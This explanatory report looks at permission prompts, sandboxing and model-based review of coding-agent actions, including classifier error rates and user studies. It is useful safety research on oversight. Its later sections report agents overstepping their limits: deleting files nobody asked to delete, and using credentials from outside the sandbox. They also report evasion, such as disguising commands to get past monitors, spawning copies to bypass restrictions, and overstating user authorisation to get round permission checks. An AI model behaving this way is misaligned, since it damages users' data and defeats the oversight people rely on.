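*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to ration prompts. The system blocks known dangerous actions, allows known low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. According to the paper, broad categories will block safe actions, while very detailed ones become hard to maintain.

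Opaque commands such as `python3 setup.py` are the most serious problem for any scheme that rations prompts, because a system can't rank an action whose effects it can't predict. Treating every such command as dangerous will use up the user's limited attention on prompts, while treating them all as routine may let the most harmful action run without one. A sandbox can help by limiting what the command could damage, so the designer no longer has to predict what it will do.

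## The view that automated review should replace approval of each action

Rationing prompts still leaves a person to answer those that remain. Supporters of automated review think a model should answer nearly all of them, since people approve most without reading them. The agent would ask a person only when it and the reviewing model could not resolve a prompt.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts make users less safe, because frustrated users turn off the protections or approve commands they don't understand. They also argue that the agent should not review itself, because its job is to complete the task and it may treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

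Vendors often combine automated review with confinement, which limits what an agent can do in the first place.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that combines file isolation, which restricts the agent to certain folders, with network isolation, which restricts it to approved servers. Each depends on the other, because an agent with an open network connection could send out any secret it can read, and an agent with access to the whole disk could get around the network limit.

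The operating system enforces these limits on every script or program that a command starts, so they hold even for an opaque command such as `python3 setup.py`.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. At that rate, a developer who used to get 200 prompts a day would get 32, about as many as the developer in the rationing example had time to read.

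Confinement also suits people who could not judge a permission prompt even if they read it. Anthropic designed Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, assuming that many users can't interpret shell commands. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has shared.

However, a sandbox doesn't check whether an action is what the user wants. An agent that can write to the project folder can damage the project, and Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can leak anything it can read. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also covers only shell commands, not the file-editing tools or any outside tools the user has connected.

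Some jobs can't be done inside a tight sandbox. Grigorev's agent had to connect to AWS to move his website, and a sandbox that allowed the connection could not have distinguished creating a server from deleting a database. Giving the agent a login with fewer permissions would have helped more. When a job requires permissions that could do damage, something has to judge each action.

### How auto mode sorts actions

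In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called a classifier makes that judgment. Anthropic's documentation sets out the order in which the harness handles an action, with some exceptions:

1. The user's own rules apply first. A narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, still lets a command run. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
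2. Reading, searching and editing files in the project folder happen at once. Users can check and undo such edits through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower check is rare.

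The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised the action, a stricter test than whether the action helps with the task. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work in a code project). The agent found matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

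Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also hides what the tools return, since a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up a job number, the classifier can't check that the number is correct.

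When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, ordinary permission prompts return. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

By default, auto mode currently blocks `terraform destroy`, the command that deleted Grigorev's database. It would probably have stopped the first attempt and required him to approve that specific deletion, giving him another chance to notice the mistake.

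### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for the classifier on two sets of real actions by its employees' agents. Out of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, the classifier blocked about 40 benign ones (0.4%). It missed about nine (17%) of 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond what the user authorised.

The rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30% of dangerous actions.

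The interval accounts only for chance, not for how the 52 cases were collected and used. They came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no dangerous action that everyone overlooked. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to choose what information the classifier receives. A system usually does better on cases its designers tuned it on than on new ones.

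The 17% miss rate also reflects a choice about how often to block safe actions. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the safe ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but let more dangerous actions through.

Suppose that 10 of an agent's next 10,000 actions are harmful. At Anthropic's error rates, auto mode would stop about eight of them, miss two and block 40 safe actions. Five out of six blocks would be false alarms. That many false alarms would give a person reason to stop reading prompts, but the classifier would keep checking every action, and after a wrong block the agent usually just retries once without involving the user. Herley's argument depends on the value of users' time, so it is much weaker when a model reviews the actions.

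False alarms make it hard to tell from the number of blocks how much harm the classifier prevents. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if each safe action has a 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session with 26 safe actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Sessions of that length could produce Gusto's figure even if none of its agents had tried anything dangerous.

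The first independent test produced much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Each request made the user's aim clear but did not specify exactly what the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those it should have stopped (95% interval 74% to 87%).

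Part of the reason is that 37% of the actions were edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. But among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually hard cases. How much their result matters in practice depends on how often users give vague instructions about risky work, which neither test measured. Anthropic has since switched the classifier's default to a newer model and added rules, so both results may be out of date.

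### The comparison of flagged sessions

Tests of the classifier alone can't show whether people who use auto mode suffer less harm, so Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

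Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The gap also appeared at the other severity levels Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. A user deciding which mode to choose needs to know the risk across all sessions, and that depends on how often each kind is flagged. Anthropic doesn't give those rates. With invented ones, the ranking can reverse:

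| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 72 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

Auto mode would look worse overall if its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as the other sessions. That could happen if, for example, a classifier block made a session more likely to be flagged, because the flagged group would then include many sessions where nothing went wrong. If both kinds of session were flagged equally often, auto mode's advantage would be as large as it looks.

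The users may also have differed. Auto mode was not yet the default in May and June, so people had to turn it on. Anthropic had advised against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure, and anyone who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work with manual approval. Auto mode also didn't support some older models, which may be more prone to mistakes. Both differences would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is.

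On the other hand, people may use auto mode for longer tasks, which give an agent more chances to do harm in each session. That would make auto mode look worse than it is. Anthropic also doesn't say how many sessions it graded, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

Assigning users to a mode at random and counting serious harm across all their sessions would avoid most of these problems. The existing comparison is some evidence that auto mode is no worse than prompts as people actually use them, but it can't show that auto mode more than halves the harm.

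### From an option to the default

Auto mode went from a trial feature to the default on several Claude Code plans in less than five months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature on 24 March as a research preview for Team plans. It became available to all users on 10 July. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless someone had set a different default. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on those plans the next week.

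The change has since reached business customers. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Manual mode remains the starting mode for automated runs with no user present and for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review for Codex, in April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that approves or denies requests to leave the sandbox, in place of the user. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex use, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 actions outside the sandbox. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

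Trębacz and colleagues also report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, so it rarely blocks actions that users would allow. This result provides little evidence of safety, because users who rubber-stamp prompts also approve dangerous requests. Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour.

Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer can open files before deciding whether to block an action, which helps with opaque commands such as `python script.py`. The reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Cursor has made Auto-review the default for new users.

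GitHub Copilot has a more cautious version in the code editor VS Code. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes an option, Assisted permissions, in which a model reviews each tool call and the user gets a prompt for any call the model does not approve. Manual permissions remain the default unless an organisation has changed that setting. Vibe, the coding agent from the French AI company Mistral, also uses a model to review calls.

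The products differ most in what happens after the reviewing model objects:

| Product | What the model reviews | If it objects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most actions other than reading and project edits | The agent tries another way; prompts return after repeated blocks |
| Codex | Requests to leave the sandbox | The agent finds a safer way or asks the user |
| Cursor | Actions that allow rules and the sandbox don't cover | The agent gets an explanation; some blocks lead to a prompt |
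| Copilot in VS Code | Each tool call | The user gets a prompt |
| Mistral Vibe | Calls that existing rules and approvals don't settle | The agent tries a safer way; the user gets a prompt if risky calls continue |

Sending every objection to the user, as Copilot does, lets a person make the final decision on anything the model flags as suspicious. It also brings back some of the interruptions, and if most objections are false alarms, users may learn to click through those too.

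### Who produced the evidence

Most of the evidence for automated review comes from companies that sell it. They have a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, since Anthropic says that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also ran the experiment with 1,053 testers in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

Outside firms ran some of the other tests at Anthropic's request. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or file to take control of the agent. None of its 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, which has no classifier. Since the models resisted nearly every attack without the classifier, the test provides little evidence of how much protection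 it adds.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly. He still wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection, and he prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic's engineers likewise describe auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox rather than a replacement for it.

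### What users lose when they stop approving

A user who reads prompts learns what the agent is about to do in time to object. With automated review, they may find out only when the work is finished. Auto mode makes this more likely by encouraging Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

Some companies have people review the result instead of each action. At Adobe, agents in auto mode build and check web pages, and engineers then review the finished changes. This works for code that is not yet in use, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database or sending an email.

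Automated review also makes it less clear who is accountable, because a user in auto mode has agreed only to let a model decide, instead of approving each action. Supporters can reply that a reflexive click is not real consent either. A reviewing model can also record its reasons, as the one in Codex does, which helps an investigator work out what went wrong. But a model can't be held responsible for a loss, so the employer or vendor still has to decide who will be.

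### When a model misreads consent

Unlike a reviewing model, the user knows what they meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the version history on the server. The request is related to the force-push but doesn't authorise it. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as permission for similar actions later.

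Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Interpreting consent more strictly blocks actions the user did ask for, while interpreting it more loosely allows more actions that go beyond what the user authorized.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, users can clear a block only if they name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it leaves out the branch. An approval normally covers one action. The classifier also applies limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push". But in a long session, Claude Code can drop the message that contained a limit when it condenses the conversation, so a deny rule is safer for anything that must never happen.

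A user who clicks yes without reading doesn't use their knowledge of what they wanted the agent to do. The objection is therefore much stronger against replacing careful users than against replacing those who approve everything.

### Which prompts to keep

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise use bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. It also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

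For someone who approves prompts without reading them, automated review is nearly always the better choice if it is available. It saves them the clicks as well as the reading, and it stops some harmful actions they would have approved. Even if ignoring prompts is better than reading them all, it can still be worse than having a model review them.

Users can also keep a few prompts while a model handles the rest. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule forces a prompt for chosen commands even in auto mode, so a developer could require one before every deployment to a live system. If actions the classifier blocks come back to the user as prompts, those prompts are also much more worth reading than routine requests. In the example with 10,000 actions, about 1 in 6 blocked actions was harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all actions.

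## How often a prompted action is harmful

The 1 in 1,000 figure in that example is invented, and there seems to be no published measurement of the real base rate. The rate determines how much a user must read to come across one harmful action. Suppose a prompt takes six seconds longer to read than to click through. A user would spend about 1,700 extra hours reading for every harmful action they saw if the base rate were one in a million, and 10 extra minutes if it were one in 100.

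If one prompted action in a million is harmful, ignoring prompts is easy to defend unless that one action would be ruinous. If one in 100 is harmful, ignoring them is hard to defend unless the harm is trivial or the prompt wouldn't reveal it. Herley's argument carries over to agents only if the rate is low, and users trust agents too much only if the rate is higher than they think.

### Why a 97% approval rate is not a 97% safety rate

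Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts, but this doesn't mean that 3% of the actions are harmful. People approve some harmful actions and refuse some safe ones. If b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the share of safe actions that users refuse, then

share of prompts refused = b × c + (1 − b) × f

Anthropic has published only the left-hand side, and very different values on the right add up to the same 3%:

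| Base rate | Catch rate | Safe actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 3.0% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 2.5% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 1.1% | 97% |

If the catch rate is known, the approval rate sets an upper limit on the base rate, because b × c can't be more than 3%. If users stop half of all harmful actions, at most 6% of prompted actions are harmful. If they stop a tenth, the limit is 30%, which is too high to be very useful.

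People also interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to harm. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use listed common reasons for interrupting Claude Code, including the missing context and slow work already mentioned. Another 7% of interruptions came from users who had enough help to continue alone, 7% from users who wanted to do the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their requirements. The list has no category for stopping an agent that was about to do damage, although "excessive" work may include some such cases.

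*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users pushed back after roughly 46% of the instructions they gave an agent, mostly by correcting it after it had finished. An objection doesn't necessarily mean that the agent did harm, so this figure can't be read as the rate of harmful actions.

In the same study, when people relied on the agent to write all the code, it contained 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote alone. An approved file edit that adds a vulnerability is harmful, but it can look like any other edit in a permission prompt. Any estimate of how often actions are harmful therefore depends on whether it counts faulty code or only immediate damage such as deletions and leaks.

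### What the published figures count

Anthropic and OpenAI have published three figures that people might mistake for a base rate:

| What the company counted | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that looked irreversible (Anthropic) | 0.8% | 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents |
| Moderate-severity alerts (OpenAI) | About 1,000 | Tens of millions of internal coding trajectories |
| Attempts to get around restrictions and similar behaviour (Anthropic) | Fewer than 0.01% | Monitored internal completions |

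A trajectory is the full record of an agent's run, and a completion is a single response from the model. The three figures count different events in different units, so combining them would not produce a meaningful rate.

The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's February study, in which Claude classified a random sample of tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's public API. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is usually what the user wants. Deleting a database that has a backup is reversible but can take a service down for hours. The harmful share could therefore be higher or lower than 0.8%.

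Claude also rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10. Among the groups of similar actions that Anthropic lists, the riskiest averaged 6.0. These actions hid code that steals access keys inside what looked like an ordinary feature. Anthropic suspects that many such actions were security tests, but it could not tell tests from real use. Privacy rules also prevented its researchers from checking the underlying data by hand.

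The alerts OpenAI reported in March 2026 come from a model that checks the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of misalignment, meaning the agent is pursuing something its users or developers don't want. The monitor covered 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. It caught agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet.

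Many of the 1,000 alerts came from deliberate tests, so fewer than 1,000 were real cases. The monitor may also have missed some real cases. It flagged everything that employees had reported independently, but that is a weak check because employees can overlook problems too.

Anthropic monitors its own staff's agents for similar behaviour. It found attempts by Claude Opus 5 to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. It also found agents running a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model launched other agents with permission checks turned off.

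Anthropic's figure of fewer than 0.01% is per completion, and one session can involve hundreds of completions. If 1 in 10,000 completions contained such an attempt and the attempts were spread evenly, about 3% of sessions with 300 completions would include one. The true share may be much lower, since Anthropic gives only an upper limit.

Both companies' monitors probably miss much of the harm that matters to users. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

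- it is overeager and goes beyond what the user would approve;
- it makes an honest mistake, such as thinking that a shared resource is only for testing;
- an attacker has planted instructions in something it reads;
- it is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own.

A monitor that checks for agents evading restrictions is unlikely to flag an honest mistake. Grigorev's agent, for example, deleted his course database without evading any restrictions.

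All three figures also include actions that never trigger a prompt. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex use, 720 in 10,000 actions would have interrupted a person. If every harmful action were among those 720, the rate of harmful actions per prompt would be about 14 times the rate per action.

Anthropic's test of its auto mode classifier does not provide a base rate either, because Anthropic collected the 52 dangerous actions separately from the 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 0.5%, but that figure depends on how many examples of each kind Anthropic collected. Anthropic says the dangerous set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it.

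### The 290 reports of file misuse

Public reports show more about what goes wrong. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 of them, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, leaving out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Users had filed 205 of the reports as issues on the code-hosting site GitHub. The others came from social media, product forums, blog posts and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

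Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it had any effect. User review was a factor in 105 reports, including the 80 with automatic approval and the 31 with uninformative prompts, and some had both.

Most reports had other causes too. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 of them, and harness failures to 218. A more attentive user would not necessarily have prevented the harm in all 105 cases.

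The reports can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many sessions or prompts they came from. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and GitHub Copilot for 28, but this could mean that more people used Claude Code for this kind of work or that its users reported more problems. Similarly, 80 reports (28%) involved automatic approval, which would suggest that automatic approval is dangerous if it accounted for 5% of all agent use, but not if it accounted for half.

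People are also more likely to report serious harm than minor harm, and they can't report harm they haven't noticed. In 83% of the reports where it was clear whether the user noticed the harm, the user noticed immediately. The share is probably much lower for all harmful actions. In 8% of these reports the user never noticed, and the reports exist only because security researchers wrote them, typically about agents silently leaking passwords or keys.

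The reports are more useful for learning what kinds of harm to expect. Among the 207 that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because the shell interprets "~" as that directory.

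Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 31% were easy to fix, 29% took substantial effort to fix and 40% caused some permanent loss. The share causing permanent loss is probably lower among harmful actions in general, because people have little reason to write about a mistake they can undo in a few seconds.

### Why the rate varies

Even a perfect measurement would apply only to the agents and tasks it covered. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests in settings where they could easily do more than they were asked. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

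Across 500 scenarios, the same model overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask the user before continuing. OpenHands also completed a larger share of tasks than Claude Code (74.8% compared with 69.9%, averaged over three models), although the OpenHands results leave out runs that timed out.

Changing the model also made a difference. In Claude Code, the overreach rate fell from 27.7% with Sonnet 4.6 to 11.8% with MiniMax-M2.7.

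The wording of the request also affected how often the agent overreached. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 never overreached when the request stated what the agent was allowed to touch. With that statement removed, it overreached in 17.1% of them. In the larger set, where the scenarios varied in more ways, removing the statement raised the rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

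These are not base rates, because Qu and colleagues built a trap into every scenario and kept only scenarios where a reckless agent would set off more traps than a cautious one. Most real folders don't contain the only copy of a live system's passwords next to files that need deleting. The tests also ran without permission checks and used models that are now several generations old.

The type of task also matters. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested several coding agents and found that they changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks. On system tasks, they altered the working environment without being asked in up to 53% of runs, for example by installing software or switching to another version of the code. These are the highest rates for any agent tested. Many of the violations were minor, such as leaving behind a test script that nobody had requested, which happened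 in up to 79% of runs.

A new version of a model can behave very differently from the last one. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in which Anthropic weakened the sandbox around its models. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

These tests don't measure ordinary use, where few agents run in a sandbox that someone has deliberately weakened. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, so Mythos 5.2 may behave differently in real work. But a twelvefold difference between versions of one model shows that a user's experience with an old version may be a poor guide to a new one.

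Newer models don't always behave better. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, although it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. Someone who had learned to trust Opus 5 would have had slightly less reason to trust Mythos 5.1, even though the permission prompts looked the same.

An agent's access affects how often it does harm and how bad the harm is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, which it could not have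 done without internet access.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a much broader search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search found four, and no others that were as severe or worse. All four happened in hacking tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

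Nine in 43 is about 25 million times as high as four in 481 million. Some of this gap exists because the broad search counted only severe break-ins. But Anthropic also didn't closely examine most of the 481 million transcripts, because they showed too little sign of the internet access an agent needs to break into an outside system. Neither figure helps a developer estimate how likely an agent is to delete the wrong folder.

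### How to measure the base rate

Auditing a random sample of prompted actions would give a much better answer. Vendors or independent researchers would draw the sample from all sessions, including those where nothing seemed to go wrong, and reviewers would judge whether each action was harmful and unwanted. The sample would have to include actions that users refused, since some of the harmful ones would be among them.

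The rarer harmful actions are, the more prompts reviewers need to check to estimate how often they occur. A small audit could show whether the rate is close to 1 in 100. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and find no harmful actions, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing in the same way that it is below one in a million would take about three million prompts. For very low rates, researchers could check a larger share of risky actions, such as deletions, and then adjust the result for how common those actions are.

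Reviewers should record how severe the harm is, because many unwanted actions do little damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Counting them together with deleted databases would make a typical harmful action seem more dangerous than it is, and the worst ones less dangerous.

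An audit could reuse the two scales Anthropic applied to its flagged sessions. One measures harm from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code). The other measures how explicitly the user asked for the action.

The audit should separately record whether the harm could be repaired, how long the repair took, and whether anything was lost for good. Reviewers would also need to know what each command did, which may not be clear from its text. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that could help with harm to files. It lists the files that each command creates, changes or deletes, and holds the changes back until the user accepts them. It would not show what an agent did to a remote database or who read an email the agent sent.

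An audit should also give separate figures for harmful actions that users approved and safe actions that they refused, rather than combine them into a single safety score. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports the share of overreach that a system blocks separately from the share of required actions it lets through, because a system can block more overreach simply by blocking more of everything.

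Privacy is an obstacle because reviewers would have to see users' code and conversations. Vendors could ask for volunteers, but people who agree to share their sessions may do less sensitive work than those who refuse. Companies could avoid this problem by auditing their own employees' agents, although the results would apply mainly to their own kind of work.

An audit would also have to state the model, the product and the permission mode. Now that many Claude Code sessions start in auto mode, users see fewer prompts about routine actions, so the actions they are still asked to approve are probably more dangerous on average than those counted in the 97% approval rate. Vendors would need to repeat the audit whenever they released a new model or changed which actions require approval.

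## How much harm people stop when asked

An audit of that kind would show how many harmful actions reach people as permission prompts. How much good the prompts do then depends on what share of those actions people stop. People stopped 14% of dangerous actions in one experiment and 60% in another.

### One dangerous command per tester

The 14% comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

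Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands. It published the totals and two of the four inner figures below, and the other two follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. There were enough testers to make the 95% interval for their rate narrow, from about 12% to 16%.

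Testers rarely caught what the classifier missed, as the six commands in the top row show. They stopped 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People and the classifier apparently overlook some of the same commands, probably the ones that look least dangerous.

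Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Either habituation or sensible learning would produce this pattern. Someone who starts out treating every possible rate of harm as equally likely should put the chance that the next prompt is harmful at 1 in 12 after ten harmless prompts and at 1 in 52 after fifty. Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

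The experiment's main weakness is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose, so clicking through may have been rational for them by Herley's inequality. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful, or it could have made them hurry to finish the coding.

Earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same problem. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes one in which 53% of participants clicked through a certificate warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own login details did. In another, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Developers with a live database at stake would probably stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, though nobody knows how many more.

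The figure also mixes people who read the prompt with people who didn't. It would be about 13% if a fifth of the testers read the prompt and two-thirds of those recognised the danger, which would make reading very useful. It would be about the same if everyone read it and only one in seven recognised the danger, which would make reading nearly useless. The first case is more likely because the commands were clearly dangerous. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the volunteers knew that reviewing was their job, and they stopped 45% to 76% of unsafe actions, depending on what the prompt displayed.

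The comparison probably makes auto mode look better than it is, too. Its classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, and a command swapped into a prompt is unlikely to have much to do with the user's request. Real overreach usually arises from the task itself, which makes it harder to recognise. On Ji and colleagues' deliberately ambiguous tasks, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions it reviewed. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode blocked in these sessions, and it had a commercial interest in the result. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points, at least where the danger is obvious.

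### A simulated day with an assistant

People stopped far more harm in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an August 2026 study by Ting Yan. The 113 participants, all US residents who worked outside the software industry, supervised a scripted assistant through one day of email, travel and planning. They earned $10 for a session of about 11 minutes.

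The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for what the user asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget. Yan compared three ways of handling them.

One group approved or denied every action. The second group was asked about only ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach. A model had selected the other eight, all routine, in advance to run automatically. The third group first set a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

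| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Model-screened prompts | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s, including writing the rules |

After Yan adjusted for the order and type of action, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model-screened prompts, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

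People who had to approve every action let 94.1% of the necessary ones go ahead, so they could often tell necessary actions from overreach. They approved about 73% of all actions, far below the 97% in Claude Code, partly because more than a third of the actions they saw were overreach.

The rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules turned 199 cases of overreach into prompts, and people approved 133 of them (66.8%). The "allow" rules let another 15 cases run, and the "never" rules blocked 31. For private information, every action in the study was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". That choice was reasonable, because they couldn't know which requests would come.

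These are the shares of people who approved each case of overreach when they got a prompt about it:

| Action | Approve every action | Model-screened prompts | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
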